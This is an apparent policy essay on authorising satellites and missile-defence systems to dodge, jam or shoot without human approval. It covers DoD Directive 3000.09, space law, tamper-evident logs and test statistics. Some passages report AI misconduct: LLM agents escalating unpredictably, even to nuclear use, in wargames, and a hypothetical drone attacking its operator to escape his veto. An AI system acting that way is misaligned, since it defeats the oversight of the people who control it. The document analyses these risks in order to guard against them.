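Other researchers have let large language models play the countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with five commonly available models. Eight "nation agents", each with its own identity and history, went through a simulated 14-day crisis. They started from either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyber attack, and chose from 27 set options, from negotiating to starting a conflict. Every model escalated at first in every scenario, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Some of the escalation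 was sudden and even nuclear, and the models also tended to build up arms.

The agents played governments over two weeks, so their behavior doesn't predict that of a satellite, whose program decides whether to fire a thruster or a jammer in the next minute and often consists of a few fixed rules. The most important finding for delegation is that the researchers saw no predictable pattern in the escalation. A commander who delegates authority has to state in advance what the machine may do and when, and she can't do that sensibly if she has no idea what will make it escalate.

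Better reasoning in newer models would not be enough either. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports "sophisticated reasoning" by frontier models in simulated nuclear crises, but a sophisticated player can have good reasons to escalate. Comparing models with people is more useful. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that found human experts and language models behaved differently in wargames. This matters because an opponent who expects a human reaction may misjudge how a machine will react.

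Supporters of automation reply that a dependable defence can prevent a war from starting. Biltgen argues that an adversary who is unsure whether an attack will succeed won't attempt it. As an invented example, suppose an attacker must disable all four of a country's warning satellites at once and has a 90 percent chance against each. If the chances are independent, the plan works 66 percent of the time. Automatic defences that halve the chance against each satellite reduce that to 4 percent, provided the defences don't share a flaw. The drop is large because the attacker must succeed against all four satellites.

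Such a defence may also make the defender less likely to strike first. A government that expects to lose its satellites in the first minutes of a war has a reason to attack before that happens. If the satellites can protect themselves, or other satellites can take over their work, the government can wait and find out what is going on. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists several ways AI could cause a crisis, including machine error, speed and the loss of human "firebreaks" that stop escalation. But it argues that the outcome depends fundamentally on second-strike capability, meaning a country's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, since a country sure of that ability has little reason to rush.

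The reply works well for dodging and for backup satellites, which don't threaten anyone, but badly for a large fleet of interceptors. If Russia or China thought the fleet could stop most of its missiles, it might doubt its second-strike capability and so have a reason to act early itself. Tom Nichols warned in The Atlantic, as quoted by Defense One, that Golden Dome "could destabilize nuclear deterrence". The interceptors would also be satellites in known orbits, so an opponent planning a missile attack would want to destroy some of them first.

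### Verdicts on the four kinds of act

Machines should keep doing routine control, because operators can see within hours or days whether it works. A person should still approve the few commands that could permanently disable a satellite when there is time to ask, as there nearly always is.

An *evasive manoeuvre* is a good candidate for delegation if the satellite has lost its link or the threat is closing too fast for the ground to respond. In a crisis, commanders could reasonably widen the permission. During a slow approach in quiet times, they should keep the decision, because a person would have time to respond and a machine would waste fuel. The permission should include a fuel limit, so that an opponent can't use up the satellite's fuel by approaching repeatedly, and a check that the new path doesn't lead towards somebody else's satellite. A satellite doesn't need approval to close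 a shutter against a laser.

The usual argument for automating reversible actions is least reliable for *reversible interference*, such as jamming. A satellite may protect its own radio link automatically, but jamming another country's satellite should normally require approval. Such jamming is seldom needed within seconds, the other side may mistake it for the start of an attack, and two automatic jammers could escalate in response to each other faster than anyone could stop them. A commander might allow automatic jamming of one identified object for a few hours, using a jammer that switches itself off after a short time.

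For *destructive interception*, the case against letting the machine decide is strongest when the target is a satellite. Planned attacks leave time to ask for human approval, the machine's false alarms would do too much harm, and debris outlasts the crisis. The hardest exception is a weapon already approaching at high speed. But destroying it at close range could wreck the satellite under attack, so dodging or relying on backups would usually be better.

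Missile defence is a harder case, because a missed attack could destroy a city. If that loss is 1,000 times as bad as shooting down a peaceful rocket, the rule would favour the illustrative machine over the slow human even if only one launch in 10,000 were an attack. This is the advocates' best argument. But if the machine mistook 2 percent of harmless launches for attacks, it would shoot down six of every 300 peaceful rockets, and there could be 300 such launches a year. No government would tolerate that, and some of the rockets would belong to nuclear-armed states. Advance notice of launches and known launch sites would help, but the false-alarm rate would have to be far lower before it made sense to give the machine standing permission to fire in peacetime.

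In a large attack, each confirmed launch makes it more likely that the next one is also hostile, so a single human approval for the whole response would be reasonable. The person giving it would need confirmation from sensors that don't share software, because the false attack on NORAD's screens in November 1979 was also a massive one. For a single missile, a government that wants a human decision has to pay for the extra interceptors.

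## Who may authorise a machine to act: directives, law and command responsibility

An American commander who wants a satellite to jam or shoot without human approval must follow Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive binds the whole department, but because it is a policy rather than a statute, the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it without a vote in Congress.

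### What the directive requires

The directive defines an *autonomous* weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets by itself. The definition covers weapons that an operator watches and can stop (human on the loop) and weapons without that supervision (human out of the loop). A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may still track them, determine when to fire and steer itself to them. An operator could select a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific group, but not every aircraft of a certain model.

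These categories depend on who picks the target, which can give odd results. Suppose an operator studies one approaching satellite and orders her own satellite to jam it if it comes within 5 km. Even if her link to the satellite then fails and nobody can stop the jamming, the weapon is semi-autonomous, because she chose the target. The Congressional Research Service equates that category with "human in the loop". An order to jam *any* satellite that comes within 5 km would make the same equipment autonomous.

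The directive has no general requirement for a human in the loop. In a March 2026 primer, the Congressional Research Service notes that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". Designers must instead let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper quoted in the primer, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons and between functions of the same weapon. The judgement can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander might therefore satisfy the rule with a careful standing order, without ever seeing the target.

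A Pentagon official said in June 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. That may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it. The same report revealed that the Pentagon had approved new targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. The doctrine allows for the possibility that the armed forces will have to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

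Under the directive, a weapon must finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request input from an operator. A satellite whose link has been cut can't reach an operator, so it would have to break off. The directive also requires realistic testing, and anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

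### Senior review and waivers

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces start using them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended.

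A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review. This matters for satellites because operators can upload new software years after launch. An update that allowed a satellite to attack more kinds of targets could need approval from three officials in Washington, even if its hardware had not changed.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but cannot waive the rules on testing and lawful use. Under a law reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the secretary must tell the defence committees of Congress within 30 days, so Congress could learn about a waiver four weeks after a weapon went into service. The notice must identify the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and the expected duration, though some of this may be in a classified annex.

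Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, seven years after the first version of the directive. A Pentagon official who was asked about this in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the reviews were secret. Congress now requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, but a weapon that attacks only uncrewed satellites may not count as lethal.

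### How the directive treats the four kinds of act

The table assumes that the machine selects its own target. If an operator selects it, no senior review is necessary.

| Act without human approval | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine control | No | No |
| Dodging by an unarmed satellite | No | No |
| Jamming another satellite | Yes, if the jammer counts as a weapon | Probably not |
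| Shooting to protect an uncrewed satellite | Yes | Yes, unless an operator can stop it in time |
| Shooting at missiles from orbit | Yes | Probably |

*Routine control* and *evasive manoeuvres* fall outside the directive because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The missile warning satellite could dodge by itself without any of the three officials approving the software. This seems reasonable, since a mistaken dodge usually does little harm to others. But the exclusion depends on being able to tell an unarmed satellite from an armed one, and the thrusters that move a satellite away from a neighbour can also drive it into one. A satellite programmed to ram would presumably count as a weapon, although from the ground it might look identical to one programmed only to dodge.

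*Reversible interference* gets lighter treatment than it should. The directive covers "non-kinetic" force, which works without physical impact, so it can apply to a jammer. However, it exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment and comply with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons. Jamming a satellite's receiver seems to qualify, though lawyers would have to check the other directive. An automatic jammer might then need only the ordinary approvals for buying military equipment, despite the risk of rapid escalation.

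The directive does not cover cyber attacks on satellites. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to include them.

One exemption relevant to *destructive interception* covers weapons that defend "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles" against equipment. A bodyguard satellite protecting an uncrewed satellite might qualify, but the directive does not define "vehicle", so it is unclear whether a satellite counts. The exemption also requires that an operator be able to stop the engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A bodyguard satellite designed to fire after losing its link to the operator would not meet that condition, nor would one that fired before the operator could react, so both would need the full review.

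The Golden Dome programme might claim another exemption for its interceptors, which covers supervised weapons used in "local defense" of staffed installations against urgent or very large attacks. The weapon need not be at the installation, so putting it in orbit would not necessarily disqualify it. But defence of the whole United States is hard to describe as "local", and a cautious lawyer would send the interceptors to review.

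When one human approval covers the whole response to a large attack, it can also be unclear whether the weapon is autonomous. An officer who approves shots at forty missiles already on her display has arguably selected a specific group, but if the computer then fires at ten more that rise a minute later, it has selected those itself, and the weapon is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a similar problem on land, in which a commander sends drones against a particular tank formation that scatters before they arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, or whether the commander is responsible if the resulting strikes break the law. The same problem could arise in orbit if a targeted satellite released a smaller object after an officer approved the strike but before the weapon arrived.

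It may also be unclear which part of Golden Dome is the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change would be useful because an interceptor might only carry out commands from software on the ground, and officials who reviewed the interceptor alone would then miss the software that makes the decision.

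### The overdue update

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the secretary of defence to issue a new version of the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September.

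A search of news reports and the web on 4 December 2026 found no version later than the 2023 text. The Pentagon may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. By law, the secretary must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, but is not required to tell anyone else.

The memorandum suggests the direction of the update but doesn't settle the human's role. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers, and also for "controllable" systems, which people can monitor and correct as needed. It doesn't explain how that would work for a satellite with no link. The Council on Foreign Relations, in its introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The memorandum's accountability clause is narrower,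 since the duties it assigns to commanders concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not mistaken shots.

Congress may impose stricter rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defence bill would make the senior review a legal requirement. Systems would have to allow human supervision, have some means of being stopped, and record why they selected a target. The department would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Read strictly, the supervision requirement could forbid a satellite from using a weapon while its link is down, which is when advocates of autonomy most want it.

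The bill is not law. The House narrowly passed its version in July 2026, while Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiators were still working on a final text in November, as Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported.

### When the machine causes harm

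International law makes states and people responsible for what a machine does, whatever the directive permits. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. A government therefore remains responsible for a manoeuvre even if no officer ordered it or if a contractor wrote the code.

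The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not conventional interceptors, and it has no rule about autonomy. Article IX requires a state to consult others before any activity that it has reason to believe would cause them harmful interference. A state cannot do this in the two seconds before an automatic jammer switches on. It could consult them when it deploys the jammer, but it would probably prefer to keep the jammer secret.

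Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. If the object damages another country's satellite in orbit, the launching state pays only if the damage was its own fault or that of people for whom it is responsible.

If the American warning satellite dodged a harmless approaching object and hit an Indian communications satellite, India would have to prove fault, which the convention does not define. Since a program isn't a person, India would need to find a human failure, such as engineers leaving out a check for other satellites in the way, or a commander switching the system on despite a known defect. The United States would hold most of the evidence. If the satellite had only jammed the Indian one, India might have no claim, because the convention defines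 damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property.

States have rarely used the convention. Canada brought the best-known claim after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over its territory in 1978. It asked for about six million Canadian dollars and settled for three million. Lawyers disagree about whether the convention applies between countries at war.

A false alarm could also weaken a government's legal case for using force. The United Nations Charter permits force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States claimed self-defence against Iran, and the International Court of Justice held that it had to prove Iran had attacked it. By the same reasoning, a government that shot down a foreign satellite would have to prove that an attack had occurred, and its own machine's alarm would be poor evidence.

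Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict requires attackers to aim only at military objectives and to do what is feasible to verify them. They must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack. A commander who delegates to a machine has to meet many of them in advance, for every case her order covers. This is manageable for an order to jam one named military satellite for an hour, because her staff can find out who else uses it. It is much harder for an order to shoot at anything that comes close, since many satellites serve both civilian and military users.

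### What command responsibility means

In everyday military usage, command responsibility means that a commander answers for whatever her unit does, including what its machines do. She can lose her post over a bad shot even if she broke no law.

In criminal law, "command responsibility" has a narrower meaning. Commanders are guilty if they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, and a program can't form criminal intent. A commander might still be guilty for her own order, for instance if she activated a weapon knowing that it couldn't distinguish military satellites from civilian ones. An honest mistake with a well-tested weapon would probably not be a crime.

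A state may pay for a mistake for which no individual is punished. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, without accepting legal liability. No one had been convicted over the warship crew's actions. Delegating decisions to machines would probably make this outcome more common.

### Nuclear decisions and China's position

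Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president can order their use. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use them.

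A later administration can withdraw these promises. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and its accompanying guidance, which had forbidden agencies to remove the human from those same nuclear actions. A classified annex may contain a replacement. The Senate draft would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

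A ban on automatic launch also does little to restrict the software on a missile-warning satellite. If that software mistakes sunlight for missiles, or turns the telescope away during a crisis to avoid an approaching spacecraft, the president will still decide whether to launch, but with worse information. The 2022 promise was better in this respect because it covered "informing" the decision as well as carrying it out.

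China has sounded stricter than the United States about autonomous weapons in general. In United Nations talks in 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But its position papers describe unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, operate with no human involvement throughout the process, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed what people expect of them. If a weapon must have all five features, hardly any weapon qualifies. A Chinese satellite that automatically jammed or destroyed an uncrewed American one would not be lethal, and if it had an off switch, it would lack a second feature.

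About 30 countries want autonomous weapons banned before they become common, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States doesn't support a ban, and the main talks on these weapons work by consensus, so a single state can prevent agreement. Neither the United States nor China currently has a policy that rules out automatically jamming the other's satellites.

### Thresholds, locks and logs

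The Space Review essay that claimed signal delay makes autonomy unavoidable also proposes an "authority architecture" for spacecraft. It raises the question of who would hold legal authority, and who would be responsible, if a vehicle such as True Anomaly's Jackal approached or intercepted a hostile satellite without human approval. Existing law answers more of this than the essay suggests, since the United States would be responsible for the act and a commander for her order. But American policy gives little guidance on spacecraft that are unarmed or carry only a jammer, and the proposal could help there.

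The essay proposes that Space Force doctrine set the thresholds beyond which a machine may decide for itself and state who is responsible for its errors. Writing this down is a good idea, but the thresholds themselves should not be in doctrine. The Space Force publishes much of its doctrine, so an opponent who read that a satellite dodges at 20 km could stay at 21 km. The right threshold also changes with the base rate of attacks, and doctrine is slow to change. The Space Force also mainly trains and equips units, while combatant commanders direct their operations. Doctrine could specify who may delegate each kind of act and what an order must contain. A named commander could then set the distances, fuel limits and expiry date in a signed, secret order.

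The essay also recommends that builders include hardware locks from the start, since adding them to finished satellites would be expensive and might fail. A timer could cut power to a jammer after ten minutes, or a switch could keep a weapon disconnected until a coded message arrived from the ground. Such a lock would still work if an intruder had taken over the main computer. But hardware can enforce only what it can measure, such as time, power or the number of shots. It can't determine whether an approaching satellite is hostile, and if its designers choose the wrong limit, nobody can replace the part in orbit.

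The last part of the proposal is a secure log of every decision the satellite makes while out of contact, which commanders can examine when the link returns. Engineers usually protect such a log by storing in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If somebody alters an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next. An intruder with full control of the satellite could recalculate all the codes, so ground controllers also need an earlier code for comparison, or the satellite needs a sealed chip that signs each entry. These measures make tampering detectable, which is more realistic than the "immutable" record proposed in the essay.

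To help assign responsibility, the log would have to contain the sensor readings, the software version, and the order in force, including who signed it. It should also include the approaches that the satellite decided to ignore, because otherwise nobody could find the attacks it missed. In the Vincennes inquiry, investigators used the ship's recordings to correct the crew's account, but that ship had survived to be examined. If an attacker jams a satellite's link and then destroys the satellite, the log is lost unless the satellite has already sent a copy to a neighbour.

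A log also can't reverse what a satellite has done. An officer who learns from the log that a satellite has been jamming a harmless neighbour for an hour can stop the jamming and explain the mistake to the owner. If the satellite has destroyed the neighbour, she can find out who wrote the faulty order, but the debris will remain, and the other government may have responded before she regained contact. That government would also have little reason to believe a secret American record. Commanders who expect to lose contact should therefore delegate mainly acts that they can still stop or correct when it returns.

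## What testing before deployment would have to show

Before a commander authorizes a satellite to act out of contact, she needs evidence that it will do what her order says. For weapons, the Department of Defense directive on autonomy describes what that evidence should be. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. It must also show that the weapon stays within its commander's limits, and that failures will be few and have small consequences.

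The previous version of the directive said "ensure" instead of "provide sufficient confidence". Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, because no number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work. But the directive doesn't say how much confidence is sufficient. It leaves officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and says only that the standard should match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

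The directive counts a failure even when it is caused by operator error, jamming, decoys or a situation nobody foresaw. A contractor therefore can't excuse a mistaken shot by saying the enemy fooled the sensor. A weapon that avoids mistakes by never engaging anything also fails under this definition.

These requirements don't apply to an unarmed satellite that only takes evasive action, but its builders would still be wise to run a lighter version of the same tests.

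### The claims a test programme has to support

A commander deciding whether the missile warning satellite may dodge by itself needs limits on both false alarms and missed attacks, since a program could avoid every false alarm by never moving the satellite, or avoid missing any attack by always moving it. The acceptable limits depend on how much harm each mistake does and on how many false alarms the operators will tolerate. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which frequent false alarms led pilots to switch off critical alarm systems. Satellite operators could switch off the dodging program for the same reason, even if each false alarm used only a little fuel.

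The satellite also has to behave safely outside its *operating envelope*, the range of conditions in which engineers have tested it and commanders permit it to act. It has to detect that it has left the envelope, which is difficult, and then switch to a simple fallback. The obvious fallback for a jammer is to stop jamming. Doing nothing is safe for a satellite that dodges attacks only if nobody is attacking, so the commander has to decide in advance whether to risk dodging when there is no attack or staying put during one.

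Testers need to run separate tests in which skilled people try to fool the system. They also need separate tests of whether it interacts safely with other systems, because two programs that each behave sensibly alone may trigger hostile responses from each other. Testers can run the satellite's software against copies of itself and against allied systems. They won't have access to the Chinese software, so they will have to write several programs based on guesses about how it might respond and see whether any of them leads to an exchange of jamming.

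Finally, testing has to show that operators can stop the system, or that it can continue safely with reduced abilities. Testers should measure how long the stop command takes to work, including when the main computer has frozen and when the link is barely working. They should also disable one sensor at a time. For example, a satellite that has lost its second sensor might still be allowed to dodge, but no longer be allowed to jam signals.

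The satellite's decision log can help with all of these tests. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* proposes that contractors show, before the government accepts a system, that it records what it observed, how confident it was, and how it scored each option. This record would help testers notice when a satellite correctly ignored a harmless visitor only because its camera was pointing elsewhere. The essay warns against having a second model write the explanation afterwards, because that produces a plausible account rather than a true one.

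### From written requirements to trials in orbit

Testing starts with turning the commander's order into statements that someone can check. The earlier order, to dodge at 20 km if the ground doesn't answer, leaves some questions open. If the sensor may be wrong by a kilometre, should the satellite move when the measured distance is 20.5 km? Does a garbled reply from the ground count as an answer? Finding such gaps on paper takes little work. But a complete set of requirements doesn't show that any program meets them, or that they are the right ones.

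A bad requirement can be dangerous even if the program meets it perfectly. In a scenario that an Air Force colonel described in 2023 and later called a thought experiment, a simulated drone earned points for destroying air defences and attacked its own operator because he could veto its strikes. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, points out that no such simulation took place, but argues that a real test with that result would have been a success, since testers are supposed to find such behaviour before the enemy or the public does.

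Each act should have its own requirements. In the Air Force handbook *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, Livermore and Leonard (2020) treat autonomy as a property of particular tasks over a particular period, and consider arguments about a whole system's "level of autonomy" unhelpful. On this view, evidence that the warning satellite dodges well doesn't count towards permission to jam.

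*Simulation* comes next. It can run thousands of imaginary approaches overnight, including attacks that nobody would stage with real spacecraft, so it is the best way to find ordinary programming errors and compare thresholds. However, it can only include problems its designers knew about, and they may have made the sensors too clean or the opponent too stupid.

In *hardware-in-the-loop* tests, engineers connect the satellite's actual computer, and sometimes its sensors, to simulated inputs. These tests can reveal that a calculation takes four seconds on the flight computer but a tenth of a second on a desktop machine, or that the clocks in two units are out of sync. But because the inputs are simulated, a test in which the Sun never enters the camera's view won't show how the computer handles glare.

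*Ground trials* use real sensors, thrusters and radios, along with the people who will operate the system. Testers can cut the radio link without warning and observe how the satellite and the crew respond. But Hobbs and colleagues note that nobody can completely reproduce the radiation, gravity and other conditions of space on Earth. Testers can observe real satellites through a telescope on a mountain, but this can't show them how an object approaching from a few kilometres away will look in images from a satellite's own camera.

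*Live trials* in orbit remove most of these doubts but raise others. They are expensive, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a mistake could cause a collision whose debris leads to more collisions, so operators will run only a few. They can fly a friendly satellite towards the warning satellite to see whether it dodges, or jam one of their own receivers. A missile defence crew can shoot at a test missile but can't rehearse against hundreds of enemy missiles at once. The people playing the attacker in these trials have also read the safety plan, so they may not act as a real enemy would.

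The handbook suggests ways to get more out of live trials. Testers can combine real vehicles with simulators operated by people and with computer-generated vehicles, which the armed forces call live-virtual-constructive testing. They can also try the software first on a cheaper substitute vehicle. In space, that might be a satellite near the end of its life, protected by run time assurance, a separate on-board monitor that replaces any command that would break a safety limit.

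Another option is *shadow mode*, in which the system receives live data and records what it would have done but can't act. This is the best way to count false alarms, because harmless approaches are common. Testers learn almost nothing about missed attacks if nobody attacks. They also can't learn how the approaching spacecraft would have reacted if the satellite had moved.

### How many successes are enough

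If a satellite fails in a share *p* of all encounters, and live trials are independent, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A satellite with a 14 percent failure rate would still pass 20 in a row about 5 percent of the time. Twenty straight successes therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14 percent.

To find the number of trials that a stricter claim requires, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

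*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. If the satellite fails once, testers have to count that failure, and they need about 4,700 trials in total, with no other failures, to support the 1-in-1,000 claim. If engineers fix the fault instead, the software is a new version and, strictly speaking, the count starts again.

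A satellite that only just meets the standard will also probably fail the test. Even one with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the allowed rate, has a 37 percent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. A satellite would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90 percent chance.

The earlier rule for comparing expected losses can show how strict the false-alarm standard needs to be. Letting the machine act is better than doing nothing only if its false-alarm rate *f* is below *bdM* / ((1 − *b*)*F*). The symbols, detection rate and losses are the same as before, including the assumption that a mistaken shot is 1,000 times as bad as a needless dodge.

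| Act and share of approaches that are hostile | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Harmless approaches to pass without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge, 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 105 | 314 |
| Shoot, 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,042 | about 3,100 |
| Shoot, 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 105,000 | about 315,000 |

If a hundred satellites each had one harmless visitor a week, shadow mode would supply enough approaches to test the dodge in a little over three weeks. Testing the shot for use in quiet times would take about 60 years. The costs and the number of visitors are invented, but the ratio between the two test lengths depends mainly on how much worse a mistaken shot is than a mistaken dodge. Meeting these limits would show only that the machine is better than doing nothing. Where a person has time to decide, the machine would also have to make better decisions than that person.

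Testers would need separate trials to measure how often the satellite misses an attack. Showing that it misses fewer than 5 percent of attacks would take 59 staged attacks without a miss, which is manageable in simulation but very expensive in orbit.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real encounters. Suppose testers invent 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times with slightly different sensor noise. If the satellite's success depends mostly on the scenario, the 3,000 runs amount to closer to 30 independent trials, and 30 trials without a failure only bound the failure rate below about 10 percent.

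A gap between the simulation and reality is a bigger problem. Suppose 1 percent of real encounters involve something that the simulation gets wrong, and the satellite mishandles all of them. It will fail at least 1 percent of the time in orbit, even if it has passed a million simulated trials. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the testers would have to know that such encounters are rarer than that, which they can learn only from real encounters. They can check the simulation of harmless approaches against thousands of recorded ones, but they have almost nothing to check the simulation of attacks against.

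Testers can partly address this problem by using the simulation to predict the result of each live trial before running it. If the predictions are consistently correct, the simulated trials deserve more weight. But 20 correct predictions are too few to show that the simulation is rarely wrong, just as 20 successful dodges are too few to show that the system rarely fails.

Opponents don't choose their attacks at random. If a satellite fails in one situation out of 1,000 and an opponent discovers which one, the satellite will fail in every attack. No failure rate from random trials can rule this out. The useful evidence is a record of how long skilled people tried to fool the satellite, how much they knew about it, and how the engineers responded to each successful attempt. Even if no attempt succeeded, the record mostly shows that the system can resist a team about as good as the one the government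 hired.

These calculations treat the system as a sealed box. Engineers may reasonably object, especially about simple programs, that they know how the system works and can test its weak points deliberately. If a decision to dodge depends on three yes-or-no conditions, somebody can check all eight combinations in an afternoon. A well-known argument in 1985 was about how far this kind of understanding can replace realistic trials.

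### Parnas and the Eastport panel

In 1983, President Reagan asked scientists for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on real-time software for military aircraft for more than eight years, joined a panel that advised the programme on computing. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he says he had no political objection to the programme and had not previously opposed defence work.

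Parnas argues that software can't be tested in the same way as most other engineered systems. In a system that changes smoothly, such as a beam under a load, a small change in the input makes a small change in the output, so engineers can test it near its limits and be fairly sure of what happens in between. Software has an enormous number of separate states and doesn't change smoothly, so it can work in 10,000 situations and fail completely in one that looks much the same. With 100 yes-or-no conditions, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to check.

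Wood gives the example of six F-22 fighters that lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. Apparently some of the code could not handle the change of date. The flight was not extreme, so a test programme that concentrated on high speeds and hard turns would have missed the fault.

According to Parnas, software becomes reliable because people use it in realistic conditions and fix what goes wrong. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to make changes, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A strategic defence could not become reliable this way. Nobody could test it realistically before a nuclear war, and the war would be over before anyone could repair it. The software would have to recognise targets and decoys whose characteristics the enemy could change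 on the day of an attack, run on a network the enemy was damaging, and meet strict deadlines under an unpredictable load. It would also be larger than any earlier software, with parts that different teams kept changing.

Parnas also doubted that the system could be made to fail gently. He had seen that work only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack. He concluded that even if the programme succeeded, no one could have any confidence that it had.

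The Eastport Study Group, the panel Parnas had left, published its report, *Summer Study 1985*, in December 1985. The panel thought the software could be built with technology that could be developed in the next several years, but it conceded a good deal to Parnas, whom it thanked in the introduction. It called battle management the "paramount" problem of strategic defence and said software technology faced "inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability.

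The panel criticised the plan to design the weapons first and write their control software afterwards. To make the job easier, it preferred to design both together, with groups of weapons that depended less on tight coordination. If each small group worked mostly by itself, testers could try out a few groups and infer how the full defence would perform.

This reply is partly right. If a thousand satellites hardly affect one another, testers can learn much about the rest by watching ten of them. But the inference fails if they all share a flaw, as satellites with identical software would. Loose coordination also wastes shots. If ten interceptors each choose at random among ten missiles, on average about 35 percent of the missiles will not be targeted. Designers can reduce the waste by letting neighbouring satellites share information, but each link adds another interaction to test.

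The two sides also had different ideas of success. Parnas took Reagan's goal literally and asked for extremely high confidence that the system would work when needed. The panel did not expect early deployments to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. A defence that stops an unpredictable half of the missiles might meet that standard, and testers could support such a modest claim with far fewer trials than Parnas's standard would require.

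The lower standard is reasonable for missed attacks but not for false alarms. A defence that stops only half of an attack is still useful, but shooting down a peaceful rocket in peacetime has no comparable benefit. The more authority a system has to fire without approval, the more chances it has to make that mistake. Parnas's demand for high confidence still seems right for false alarms, even to those who think he asked too much of the defence in wartime.

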